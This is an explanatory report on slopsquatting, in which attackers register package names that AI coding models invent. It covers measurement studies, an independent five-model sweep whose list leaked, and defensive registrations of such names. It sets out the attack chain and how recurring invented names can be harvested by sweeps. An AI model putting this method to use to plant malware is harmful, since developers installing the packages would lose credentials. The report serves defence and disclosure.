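# Who should search AI models for exploitable errors before attackers do

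## How an AI model's invented name becomes an attack, and who could find it first

AI models that write computer code sometimes refer to software that does not exist. For example, a user asks for a program that reads an unusual file format, and the model produces plausible code that relies on a *package*, a bundle of code published for others to reuse, but no package with that name exists. Models make the same mistake with code repositories and web addresses. Most of the literature calls these "hallucinated names". A plainer term is *invented name*, meaning an identifier that a model produces for something that does not exist.

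When an AI model invents the name of a software package, the install command usually fails, and the user loses a minute asking again. But the name is often unclaimed, and an attacker who registers it can put malicious code behind it and wait for the next person who gets the same answer. The companies that develop the models, the services that register the names, or outsiders such as university researchers and security firms could search the models for such names before attackers do, but it is not obvious whose job this is.

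### What a registry does, and why its names are free

A *registry* is a service that assigns unique names and serves whatever people publish under them. Python programmers use PyPI, the Python Package Index, and JavaScript programmers use npm. Domain registries do the same job for web addresses.

To install a package, a Python user types `pip install` followed by the package's name. The program pip looks up the name on PyPI, then downloads and installs that package and any others it needs. The user normally supplies only the name, so whoever controls that name on PyPI decides what gets installed.

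Under its *Name Retention* policy, PyPI lets any user upload packages and gives each name to the first user who publishes under it. A programmer who has developed a project elsewhere for years has no claim to its name on PyPI if a stranger published under it first, even if the programmer's project is famous and the stranger's is not. This openness is deliberate, since it lets a hobbyist share code without asking permission. Any user can take an unused name unless the maintainers have blocked it in advance for security reasons. The maintainers also remove malware when they learn of it, along with packages that are empty or do nothing.

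A *registrable name* is an invented name that the rules would let any outsider claim. Some invented names aren't registrable. For example, if a model invents a page on a bank's real website, no outsider can publish there because the bank owns the domain.

### From a wrong answer to running code

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, break the attack into six steps:

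1. An attacker asks a model for code.
2. The answer contains a package name that is missing from the registry.
3. The attacker publishes a malicious package under that name.
4. The registry now offers the package to everyone.
5. An ordinary user asks the model a similar question.
6. The model gives the same name, and the user installs the package.

The attacker needs only the access that every customer has. Some attackers will also write convincing documentation or set up a matching code repository, so that the package seems legitimate even to a user who checks it.

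How soon the attacker's code runs after step 6 depends on the language and the form of the package. When pip installs a Python package from source, it builds the package by running code from it with the user's own permissions, before the user has loaded anything from the package, as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains. In older projects this build code is an ordinary Python program that can read the user's SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other machines. Python packages also come ready-built, and malicious code in those may not run until the user's program imports the package.

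This last step changed for JavaScript in 2026. Until then, `npm install` automatically ran any setup scripts in a package. GitHub, which operates npm, announced in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) that the scripts would run only after explicit approval, and this became the default in July (*npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). The change removes the attacker's quickest route, but the package's code can still run later, when the user's program loads it.

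Step 6 does not need a person either, because AI coding agents can run install commands themselves. The same system may invent a name and then install whatever package is registered under it. Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, describes an engineer at the software firm Softjourn who was one command away from installing malware that an AI agent had recommended, under an invented name that an attacker had already registered. The engineer avoided it because staff there must check every AI-recommended package by hand, and this one had a repository a few days old and almost no downloads. This second-hand account from a company newsletter illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how often it happens.

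Checking each name against the registry and rejecting any that are missing fails as a defence once the attacker registers the name in step 3. The check then passes and the installation succeeds, which is why Spracklen and colleagues describe such verification as an illusion. The check protects users only against names nobody has claimed yet, and trying to install those would just produce an error message.

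### Typosquatting and slopsquatting

In *typosquatting*, the older version of this trick, an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package or website and waits for people to mistype the real name. Attackers and defenders can both work out the possible misspellings without AI. An eight-character name has roughly 600 variants with one character dropped, changed or added, and a registry can check whether each new name resembles a popular one.

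*Slopsquatting* is registering a package name that an AI model invents, so that people who follow the model's advice install the registrant's code. "Slop" is a disparaging term for AI output. Seth Larson, security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, suggested the word "slopsquatting" in April 2025 to the software developer Andrew Nesbitt, who posted it on Mastodon. Nesbitt called the practice "the AI brother of typosquatting" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

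Attacks using invented names resemble those that exploit typing errors, but a defence built for typing errors misses most invented names. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) counted the single-character edits between each of 76,489 invented Python names and the nearest real package. Only 13.4% were one or two edits away, while 48.6% were six or more away, too far for a similarity check to be much use. Deleted packages explain few of the inventions, accounting for only 133 names. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the model had offered to a Python user.

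Unlike a typing error, an invented name is the model's mistake, and the model can give the same wrong name to everyone who asks the same question. Even a careful typist will copy it exactly. Typing errors are more varied, because people make different ones and most people make none.

### The baseline measurement

Those comparisons came from a much larger test, for which Spracklen and colleagues won a Distinguished Paper Award at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The possibility that a code-writing model might recommend a malicious or typosquatted package had already been raised by 2021, when OpenAI released its Codex model, but the risk was then judged to be low. Nobody had systematically counted invented names across many models.

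The team had 16 models write Python code and 14 of the same models write JavaScript, which made 30 tests. Each test used 19,200 prompts, producing 576,000 code samples in total. Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A language model wrote the other half from the official descriptions of frequently downloaded packages, so that the requests would cover the range of things people build.

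Import lines in Python code refer to modules, and a module's name need not match the name of the package that supplies it, so the researchers could not rely on these lines to identify packages. Instead, they collected package names in three ways. They extracted names from explicit install commands, which appeared in 7% of the output. They gave each piece of code back to the model that had written it and asked which packages it needed. They also gave the model the original request again and asked which packages would help. They then compared every name with complete lists of PyPI and npm packages from 10 January 2024, and counted a name as invented if it was missing from the relevant list and therefore unavailable to install.

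The models produced 2.23 million package names, and 440,445 of them (19.7%) were for packages that did not exist. Without repeats, there were 205,474 invented names. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%, and the best open model, a small one from DeepSeek, had a rate of 13.63%. The models invented packages more often for JavaScript (21.3%) than for Python (15.8%).

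In these figures, "commercial" means three OpenAI models, because the team could not afford to test more. The rates may understate how often the models invent names, because any invented name that somebody had already registered by January 2024 counted as real. But many of the names came from follow-up questions, and a name that a model gives only when pressed is less dangerous than one in a command the user can paste. The models are now several generations old, but models still invent names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small.

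A smaller experiment produced a result more useful to attackers. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%, so a name the model invents in answer to a question tends either to recur every time or not to recur at all.

### Why recurrence helps both sides

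Suppose a model gives a particular invented name with probability $p$ each time someone asks a particular question. Anyone who asks $n$ times will see the name at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing it in ten tries is 97% if $p$ is 0.3 and about 1% if $p$ is 0.001.

The same $p$ also determines the number of potential victims. Of 1,000 users who ask the question, about 300 will see the first name and about one will see the second. So the names most worth attacking are also the easiest for anyone to find. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that attackers don't need to guess at names, because they can collect the frequent ones from mainstream models and register them ahead of the victims. Defenders can collect names the same way, with a *sweep*, which is a systematic run of many prompts through one or more models to gather the names they invent.

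A defender who sweeps for invented names by asking about web development will miss the ones an attacker collects by asking about laboratory equipment. The 43% also probably overstates how reliably a name will reach real users, because the reruns repeated each prompt word for word, while users put the same need in many different ways. Still, the names don't seem to be pure noise, which neither side could harvest. Spracklen and colleagues also tried restricting models to their likelier next words, which ought to suppress random slips, but the rate of invention rose slightly.

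### How security researchers normally handle a flaw

Software security has a long-standing custom, *coordinated disclosure*, for handling flaws that outsiders find in someone else's product. The finder privately tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public after a fix or an agreed delay. The delay gives the maker time to repair the product while few people know about the flaw, the deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, and publication lets users check whether they are affected. The arrangement assumes that the finder can identify who is responsible, that this party can fix the flaw, and that attackers are unlikely to come across it in the meantime.

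A *bug bounty* is a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws within its stated scope. The company running it publishes which products and kinds of flaw count, checks incoming reports, and pays according to severity, typically only to the first person to report a given flaw. Someone who accurately reports a serious flaw gets nothing if the programme excludes that kind of flaw or if the flaw is in someone else's product.

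These customs were made for flaws like one in pip. In July, Openwall (2026) carried a security notice that pip mishandled certain web addresses, so a malicious package index could place files anywhere on a user's disk. Users can look up the affected versions in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities under CVE-2026-13346. The notice also links to a proposed change in pip's code. Once users have the corrected version, they are no longer exposed to that flaw.

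### An invented name has no faulty line

A model has no equivalent of the line of code that the pip developers could correct, because its invented names come from the same billions of numerical parameters that produce its right answers. A developer can retrain the model, but this can also make it worse at other tasks. When Spracklen and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model further on answers with the invented names filtered out, its rate of invented names fell from 16.14% to 2.66%, but its score on a standard test of working code also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. They had also told OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral AI about their research, while withholding the master list of names from the public. All four replied, probably sincerely, that they would consider the work for future models, which is much less than releasing a numbered fix.

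Secrecy also gives less protection for invented names than for subtle programming flaws. Such a flaw may take an expert weeks to find, so keeping it secret for a few months gives real protection. Rediscovering a recurring invented name requires access to the model and a list of existing packages, both of which are easy to get. Secrecy still has some value, because a finished list saves an attacker from running the search and rare names are hard to find a second time, but defenders can't assume it will last long.

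It may also be unclear whom to tell. Many coding assistants run on models that another company developed, so a single model's invented name can reach the customers of several firms. Different models sometimes invent the same name too, although 81% of the distinct names in the 2024 data came from only one model. The remaining fifth is still a lot of names, and no single developer can deal with a name that its competitors' models also produce. Even models from the same family mostly invented different names, which suggests that a new version of a model will bring new names and that a search of the old version will become outdated.

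Whoever first registers a package name that a model has invented controls what it delivers, without help from the model's developer or any change to the model itself. An attacker can use that control to deliver malware. A defender can make a *defensive registration*, claiming the name to keep attackers from using it, so that the model's wrong answer leads somewhere harmless. The two registrations may look alike to the registry at first. PyPI's rule against packages with no functionality, which exists to stop people hoarding names, applies to defenders too.

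### Three candidates

The *model developer* can test a model before anyone else has it. After release, a developer that runs the model on its own servers may also see what users ask and what the model answers, as far as its privacy terms permit. The developer can change the model's training and, if it also makes the coding product, add a check before the product installs anything. Developers of open models cannot see or correct the answers from copies that users run on their own machines. If the search fails, the malware lands on the user's computer. The developer's reputation suffers and it may be sued, but its own systems may be untouched.

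A *registry* can see requests for packages that do not exist, whichever model prompted them, and every new registration as it happens, but it cannot see why someone made a request. A failed request that began with a chatbot looks much like one that began with a typing error. Larson said in The Register's *LLMs can't stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything* (2025) that it is "difficult, and likely impossible" to count the attempted installs that AI causes unless there is more transparency. The registry can refuse a name to everybody or remove a package after the fact, but the model will go on recommending the name. When an attack succeeds, the registry has served the malware and has to clean up. The Python Software Foundation, a non-profit, runs PyPI as a community service, under terms that leave uploads at the user's sole risk. GitHub, by contrast, both operates npm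 and sells Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

The *third party* might be a university group, a security company or a public body. It sees only the answers it pays to generate and whatever the registries make public. It can compare models from rival companies, which developers have little reason to do for each other, but its budget limits how many it can test, as in the 2024 study, which included only three commercial models. A third party cannot retrain a model or block a name, but it can report what it finds, warn the public, or register names itself. It has no customers to answer to, so it loses little if it misses a name. Its distinctive risk is that a successful search produces a list of working targets, which attackers could use without paying for their own search if the list leaked.

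## An independent sweep of five models, and the list that leaked

In April 2026 Churilov, working alone and paying from personal accounts, repeated much of the 2024 measurement on newer models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) describes giving about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models from four companies and looking for names that all five invented. The companies charged about $1,160 in total, so developers, registries, outsiders and attackers can all afford to run such a search.

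Many names on Churilov's first list turned out not to be invented, and he accidentally published the list one day after reporting it in confidence.

The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces the earlier figures of 127 shared names, 53 of them open to attackers. The old figures still circulate, for example in the abstract of a conference talk by Churilov (2026) that October.

### How the sweep worked

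The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and DeepSeek V3.2. Churilov reused the prompts that Spracklen and colleagues had released. Between 22 and 28 April the models produced 199,840 answers containing Python or JavaScript.

Churilov collected package names from the install commands in the answers and from the lines of code that load other software. He made a single request to the model for each answer, without the follow-up questions used in the 2024 study, so the names he collected are closer to what a user would see.

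In the first three versions of the paper, Churilov compared these names with saved package lists from 2025. For the fourth, he looked up the candidates on the live PyPI and npm registries in two rounds in November. He also checked when packages first appeared, because a name counts as invented if no package had it when the model produced it, even if somebody registered it later.

Anthropic's two models accounted for $629 of the cost, Google's for $427, OpenAI's for $94 and DeepSeek's for $11. Each answer cost a little over half a cent on average. A free credit from Google helped pay for its share, and no institution, government or company funded the rest. The total excludes Churilov's time, which was probably scarcer than the money, given how much he later had to correct.

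### How often the models invented names

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of prompts that led to an invented name | Share of prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

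GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst in the first column and best in the second because it refused nearly a third of the prompts. A refusal mentions no packages, so it doesn't affect the first column, but it counts as a harmless answer in the second. Of the prompts it did answer, about 3.1% led to an invented name.

In 2024, open models invented package names about four times as often, on average, as commercial ones, but DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, now has a rate within the commercial models' range. The lowest rate in Churilov's test is almost the same as the lowest in 2024. Churilov did not test coding agents that can look packages up before naming them, or smaller open models, which many people still run and which may be as bad as those of 2024.

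The comparison with 2024 is inexact in other ways too. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make the rates look too low. The extraction also missed some forms of install command. DeepSeek's public interface doesn't let customers choose an exact model version. Replies from the same period carried the identifier of a different model from the one Churilov thought he was testing. An outsider can do little about that, but a developer knows which model it is running.

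Every model invented a larger share of its Python packages than of its JavaScript packages, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. In 2024, the invented share was larger for JavaScript. Every model also invented more packages when given prompts written by a language model than when given Stack Overflow questions, so a defender who tests only real users' questions would probably find fewer invented names than an attacker who also makes up questions.

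### The names that all five models invent

Churilov measured the overlap between each pair of models by dividing the number of names both invented by the number at least one invented. The average was 0.219. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlapped most, with 344 names in common out of 1,005.

The *universal set*, the invented package names that every model in a study produces, contained 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. On these prompts, they made up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct names but 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363).

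The list is mostly Python names. The 88 PyPI names came up 28 times each on average. Four of the npm names account for most of the npm mentions, but no attacker can use them because they are in a *scope*, a prefix that npm reserves for one owner, in this case the organisation behind the JavaScript framework Ember. Another invented name from the sweep, `@opentelemetry/auto`, is also harmless because the scope `@opentelemetry` already holds 170 packages and only its owner can add to it.

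The other 12 npm names had 61 mentions between them. The lowest possible total was 60, because a name is in the set only if all five models mentioned it at least once. So in thousands of JavaScript prompts, each model mentioned 11 of these names exactly once, and the twelfth name got only one extra mention.

This doesn't show that the 12 names are harmless. Churilov ran each prompt once per model, so his data can't distinguish names that recur whenever somebody asks an unusual question from names that a model may never give again. Five models are unlikely to agree on a name by pure chance. Running the relevant prompts ten more times, as Spracklen and colleagues did, would show which names recur and would cost a few dollars.

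Shared names matter because an attacker who registers one could catch customers of several companies. Churilov suggests two reasons why different models make the same mistake. One is that tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by an informal name, and all the companies train on much the same public text. The other is that models may stretch a naming convention too far. Ember's code, for instance, loads modules with names such as `@ember/service`, but these come inside Ember's main package and nobody can install them separately. He has not tested either explanation directly.

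Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one edit away from a registered package. Invented names in the 2024 data were rarely that close to a real one, which suggests that a registry's check for confusingly similar names may work better against the shared names than against invented names in general. Some of this closeness is due simply to the number of registered names, now about 857,000 on PyPI and about 4.2 million on npm. When two edits are allowed, 81 of the 104 match a registered name, which Churilov thinks is not very informative.

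### Correct code that looked like a mistake

Churilov's first three versions started from 3,445 candidate names. A recheck eliminated about a third of them, and every model's rate fell by roughly a fifth.

The most common error in the rates came from the mismatch between Python's module names and package names. For example, a user installs the image-processing package Pillow but writes `import PIL`. Pillow grew out of an older project called PIL and kept that name for imports, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package*.

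A sweep that takes `PIL` from the code and looks for a package of that name may therefore wrongly report that the model invented a package. Churilov removed 296 of Claude Haiku 4.5's mentions, 189 of them for this reason. Of the rest, 51 referred to packages that existed when the model named them, 44 were names that no registry would accept, 11 were cases he could not settle, and one was a variant spelling of a real package.

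The universal set had the same problem. Churilov had reported 109 PyPI names and 18 npm names, but his stored data gave 121 for PyPI. Of those 121, 26 came only from correct code, three belonged to packages that already existed, one was an extraction error, and three remained unclear, which left 88. Two of the npm names also belonged to existing packages.

Some false positives probably remain. Churilov filtered out correct code with a table of about 1,157 common Python modules, so the filter would miss correct code that uses a rarer module. Most of these false positives should be names that only a few models produced, so the set of names that all five produced is likely to be more accurate than the rest.

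Such mistakes matter to whoever receives the list. A developer that trained its model to avoid these names would be training it not to write correct code, and a registry might treat a legitimate package as an attack.

But some of the names that Churilov rightly removed are still worth a registry's attention. A user whose program fails because the module `foo` is missing may well type `pip install foo`. The Python Packaging User Guide warns against doing this blindly, because the package of that name may be unrelated or even malicious. The user can therefore install an attacker's code even when the model has invented nothing. Two of the three unclear PyPI names had belonged to malicious packages that PyPI had since removed. The count excludes them because nobody could date the packages. That is sensible for measuring how often models invent names, but a defender would want to know about both.

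### Reporting names that nobody has registered

Churilov registered none of the names himself. On 29 April, the day after the last model run, he sent the list to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a company that scans open-source packages for malware, and asked them which of the names an outsider could register.

He had to ask because an outsider can't tell a free name on PyPI from a blocked one. PyPI may refuse a name even when no project or release with that name is visible, for instance because its administrators have prohibited it. A participant in an online discussion of *PEP 752*, a proposal about package names, quoted the PyPI help text that explains this.

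PyPI's team replied that 41 of the names could be registered under its prohibited-name list and its rule of treating some variant spellings as one name. Socket checked the 18 npm names and ruled out six, leaving 12. The old total of 53 is the sum of the 41 and the 12. Churilov no longer gives a total because the list has changed and PyPI never said which 41 names it meant. He has asked PyPI for the details.

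npm was harder to reach. Its security mailbox no longer took reports from outsiders, and its support portal sent reports about the registry on to a bug bounty, which Churilov considered unsuitable for academic disclosure. The bounty's terms, on GitHub's *npm Registry* page, exclude malicious packages and send people who find one back to support. The security policy that npm publishes gives the support portal as the only contact. To report malware, a user starts from the page of the offending package, as npm explains in its instructions, and a name that nobody has registered has no such page.

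PyPI's official routes fit hardly any better. PyPI's *Reporting a security issue*, updated in September 2026, directs malware reports to a form on each project's page and reports of flaws in PyPI itself to an email address. An invented name is neither malware nor a flaw in PyPI. Churilov used the email address anyway and got a useful answer, but this depended on the goodwill of a very small team. In December 2024 PyPI had one full-time security employee, according to *Project Quarantine* (2024), and volunteers handled much of the rest.

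### How the list became public

Churilov had planned to give PyPI and Socket some time with the list before he published anything. They got one day.

- On 30 April he added the full list by mistake to the public code repository that accompanied the paper. A copy also went into an open archive on Zenodo, a storage service for research data.
- On 16 May the first version of the paper came out with ten of the names in print. The second version, on 11 June, printed several more.
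- On 23 July he noticed the mistake and told Socket.
- On 26 July a stranger made a public copy of the repository, including the list.
- In August he deleted the list from the current version of the repository. Anyone could still find it in the repository's history and in the archive.
- On 7 November he removed it from the history, restricted the archived files and asked GitHub to clear its stored copies. He also informed PyPI's team of the leak, and told Socket that it had lasted longer than he had first reported.

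The stranger's copy is still online, so Churilov now treats the list as permanently public. The fourth version of the paper prints no invented name that an outsider could register. It also withdraws an earlier statement that the models' raw answers were in an archive with controlled access. The answers were never in such an archive, but verified researchers can request them from Churilov.

Putting the file in the wrong folder was an easy mistake to make, but the delay in telling PyPI is harder to excuse. PyPI could have blocked registration of the 41 names that were still available, yet Churilov told it 15 weeks after he noticed the leak. Socket, which has no control over PyPI's names, heard immediately. A university or company would probably have had a second person check what was published and a procedure for telling those affected.

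The leaked list gave only modest help to anyone already set on such an attack. Churilov paid about $105 to test DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the 344 names those two models have in common must include all 104 names in the universal set. The list saved an attacker that money and some programming, and it showed which 104 of the 344 names also work on the other three models. It would matter more to an opportunist who would never have bothered to run a sweep.

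### Did the leak lead to registrations?

The accident let Churilov test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. He had 104 names that had been public for about six months and 2,178 that he had never published. If publication leads to registrations, people should have registered a larger share of the public names.

Names that all five models invent are easier for an attacker to find without any list, so a plain comparison of the two groups would be unfair. Churilov therefore mainly compared the published names with the unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. He sorted both groups by frequency and length and used only the categories that contained names from both, which left 87 published names and 101 unpublished ones.

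He wrote the plan before looking up any registrations, which guards against picking the comparison with the most interesting answer. The only evidence of the timing is his own record, because he did not file the plan with an outside service.

| Comparison | Published names registered | Unpublished names registered |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 0 of 87 | 2 of 101 (2.0%) |
| All names | 1 of 104 (1.0%) | 24 of 2,178 (1.1%) |

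In the main comparison, the published names did slightly better, by 2.0 percentage points (95% interval for the difference, −6.9 to +2.5 points). This gap of two registrations could easily have arisen by chance, and Churilov concludes that publication had no detectable effect.

By his own calculation, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to about 10.5%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. A rise that large would mean people registering about nine of the 87 published names, when one would be normal. If the leak had led to three or four registrations, the test would probably have missed the effect. The interval is also less reassuring than it looks, because an extra 2.5 points would more than double a normal rate of 1% or 2%.

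The result is also weak evidence of what happens when attackers get hold of a list. People downloaded the archive 20 times, one person copied the repository, and nobody knows whether any of them meant harm. A file in a folder of a little-known research repository is much less exposed than a post on a forum that criminals read. The 13 current names that also appeared in print were more exposed, and the only published name that anyone registered was one of them, but one registration among 13 names is too few to support a conclusion.

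PyPI had reported that only 41 of the disclosed names were open to registration, so probably nobody, including attackers, could register many of the 87. Churilov doesn't know how many of the 101 comparison names PyPI blocks. If it blocks fewer of them, the blocking would have held down registrations of the published names and could have hidden an effect of the leak.

The experiment is decent evidence that a six-month leak of this kind did not cause a rush, but it does little to show that publishing a list is safe.

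### Who registered the 25 names

People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (roughly 1%) across both groups in about six months. Half of the registrations of unpublished names came within 89 days of 30 April, and the earliest came after 13 days.

Registration does not prove an attack. Churilov downloaded the package registered under the one published name and inspected it without running it. It contained a short descriptive file and no code. Of the 24 others, one was an empty package whose owner described it as a reservation, and 22 contained files that he did not inspect. Some of those may be malicious, and others may belong to researchers or to programmers who liked the name. Invented names tend to sound natural, and Churilov had no control group of equally natural names that no model had produced, so nobody can say whether 1% is above the usual rate of registration in a busy registry.

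The remaining name is the best evidence of harm. Somebody registered it on npm after Churilov's model runs, npm replaced the package with a placeholder, and a public database now lists it as malicious. Such a listing usually means an attack, but it can also mean a researcher's test, because the database draws on a collection that also accepts records of "security researcher activity". The collection is run by OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation.

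For someone deciding whether to pay for sweeps, the measured danger over six months is one package with a malware record among 2,282 names, plus 22 packages that nobody has checked. We would learn more from inspecting those 22 than from more statistics on the leak.

### Suggested names that had already carried malware

Churilov compared the models' answers with public malware records and found that at least 23 of the package names they suggested, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, had hosted malware before he ran his prompts. Another 15 npm names belonged to packages that are no longer published, and two of those also have malware records.

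The records don't show that the original attackers were exploiting AI models. Some may have been targeting ordinary typing errors, and the models may have learned the names from text written while the packages were online. More important for users, the models kept recommending the names after the registries removed the malware.

Churilov calls these names natural targets for slopsquatting. That seems too strong for the 13 on npm. After removing malware, npm publishes a placeholder under the same name, and all 13 had one when the models suggested them. An attacker can't take the name unless npm gives it up, and a user who follows the model's advice gets a package that does nothing, with npm's *security holder* notice that the original contained malicious code.

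The ten names on PyPI are less certain, because PyPI leaves no placeholder. When its administrators remove a malicious project, they often prohibit the name as well, PyPI's security engineer wrote in 2024. If they skipped that step for any of the ten, an attacker could register a name that has worked before and that AI models still recommend. PyPI's administrators could check all ten in a few minutes, but an outsider could find out only by trying to register them.

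## Researchers who registered invented names themselves

Churilov didn't register the invented names he found, and asked PyPI and Socket about them instead. Other outsiders have registered such names first and explained themselves afterwards. The owner of a name can see whether anyone tries to install it, while a sweep shows only that models produce it.

### An empty package called huggingface-cli

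The best-known registration came out of an early attempt to measure how often models invent package names. Lanyado (2023), then at the security firm Vulcan Cyber, put 457 programming questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and for almost 30% of them the model recommended at least one package that did not exist. In *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?*, he warned that attackers could use ChatGPT to spread malicious packages.

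In March 2024 Lanyado, by then at Lasso Security, published a larger test, *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. He put 47,803 "how to" questions about five programming languages to four models and told them to say so if they didn't know an answer, which should have discouraged guessing. Even so, 22.2% of answers from GPT-3.5 contained invented packages, as did 24.2% from GPT-4, 29.1% from Cohere's model and 64.5% from Gemini Pro. An attacker could not have used some of these names. Many of the .NET ones, for instance, began with a prefix that the registry reserves for a company such as Microsoft.

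One command the models kept suggesting was `pip install huggingface-cli`, though PyPI, the Python package index, had no package of that name. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, does have a command-line tool called `huggingface-cli`, but users get it by installing part of the `huggingface_hub` package. In December 2023 Lanyado uploaded an empty package named `huggingface-cli` to see what would happen.

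Lanyado counted more than 30,000 "authentic downloads" of his package in three months. By February, the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba research project, listed his package instead of the real tool, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024). *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports that Hugging Face also had a reference to the package and removed it after hearing from Lanyado.

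### What a download count can prove

Lanyado knew that machines download new packages automatically, because mirrors copy them and security companies scan them. He uploaded a second package, with a nonsense name that nobody would ask for, to estimate how many of these downloads to expect. But he doesn't give the second package's count or explain how he used it. A scanner that looks for imitations of well-known brands would also have fetched `huggingface-cli` and ignored the nonsense name. The total is uncertain too, since Slashdot's *AI Hallucinated a Dependency* quotes The Register as reporting more than 15,000 authentic downloads in the same three months, half of Lanyado's figure.

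One build server may fetch the same package many times, so even an accurate download count doesn't show how many people used the package. *Typosquatting NLTK on PyPI*, published on chris.partridge.tech, gives some idea of the difference through an experiment with an ordinary misspelling. A security worker registered `ntlk` after mistyping the name of NLTK, a popular language-processing library, three times in a row. The package showed users a message about their mistake and reported each attempted installation to its owner, so the count excluded mirrors that only copied it. In about seven months it recorded 28,839 installations from 10,938 internet addresses, or roughly 2.6 per address. At that ratio, 30,000 downloads would have come from about 11,000 addresses.

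People ended up at `ntlk` without any help from AI. Some of Lanyado's downloads may likewise have come from people who knew the tool as huggingface-cli and guessed the install command. SecurityWeek's *AI Hallucinated Packages Fool Unsuspecting Developers* reported that the downloads were "based on AI recommendations", but the download count can't prove that. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* calls the cause unclear.

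The case shows that an outsider could register a package name that models recommend, and that a large company's project would then send its readers to that package. That was worth demonstrating in 2024, when the danger was still mostly hypothetical.

But the empty package may also have helped the mistake spread. Before December, anyone who tried the command got an error and had a reason to look for the right one. After that, the installation succeeded, so a person testing Alibaba's instructions could easily have missed the problem.

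Other people's placeholders have been more helpful. In July 2018, William Bengtson registered 1,131 PyPI names, made by deleting the hyphens and underscores from the names of popular packages. Each one stopped the installation with an error that gave the correct name (Edge, 2020, *Further analysis of PyPI typosquatting*). The placeholders received 530,950 install commands in a little over two years.

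### A mistake copied into 237 repositories

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found an invented package name without querying any models. In July 2025 he began searching the text of npm packages for `npx` commands that referred to packages nobody had published, and in December he extended the search to GitHub. The `npx` command runs a JavaScript package and offers to download it if it isn't already on the machine. Eriksen (2026) reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that more than 200 repositories contained instructions to run `react-codeshift`, which nobody had published.

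No such package had ever existed. A model had apparently merged the names of `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, two real tools for rewriting old code automatically.

Eriksen traced all the copies to a single change to one repository on 17 October 2025. It added 47 *agent skills*, which are text files that tell an AI agent how to do a particular kind of task. A language model had written them, apparently without human review, and at least two contained the command. About 100 copies of the repository kept the file in its original place. One user had put it into more than 30 of their own repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. By 14 January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name on npm, he counted 237 repositories. None was a major project, and because people had copied the same mistake, the count doesn't show how often models made it.

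The new package was empty and had about 74 downloads on its first day, which Eriksen attributes to mirrors and scanners. He writes that downloads of an unwanted package normally then fall to zero, but this one had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. He concludes that AI agents were following the skill's instructions. That is plausible, though the downloads could also have come from people who pasted the command or from slow scanners. *What is Slopsquatting?*, a later Aikido article by Durnas, reports that the package continued to get a couple of downloads a day.

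So the registration prevented, at most, a handful of machines a day from running an attacker's code. Eriksen believes an attacker would have used the name if he hadn't registered it first. Nobody can test that, and no attacker had taken the name in the almost three months it was available. Aikido also sells tools that check packages, so it gains from publicity about the danger. But even a few machines a day would be useful to an attacker who wants programmers' credentials, and the installs would have continued for as long as the skill circulated.

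Eriksen had few other ways to stop this. Correcting the original file would not have changed the copies, and he would have had to persuade the owner of each one to fix it. Retraining the model that made the mistake would not have helped either, because the agents were now getting the name from a file. A sweep might never have found the name. Registering it once covered every copy, including one that used a different command, `bunx`, to fetch the same package from npm.

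### SquatGuard's "mcp-" packages

Lanyado and Eriksen each chose a name that they had already seen in models' answers or in people's files. In May 2026 two volunteers, working as SquatGuard, began claiming names that fit a pattern instead. The names start with `mcp-`, after the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. A model that needs such a tool can easily add a noun to `mcp-` and produce a plausible name. In their announcement on Python's discussion forum, *Slopsquatting for the common good*, the volunteers said they wanted to act before attackers noticed the opportunity. The announcement gives no evidence about which of the names models actually produce.

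Each placeholder's page explains why the name was registered. The page for PyPI's *mcp-verify* (2026), published on 4 May, begins "This is a defensive registration" and tells readers that an AI hallucination may have brought them there. It then directs them to a list of the main security risks in AI applications. SquatGuard published more packages on PyPI (2026) over the next two days and claimed at least one name on npm.

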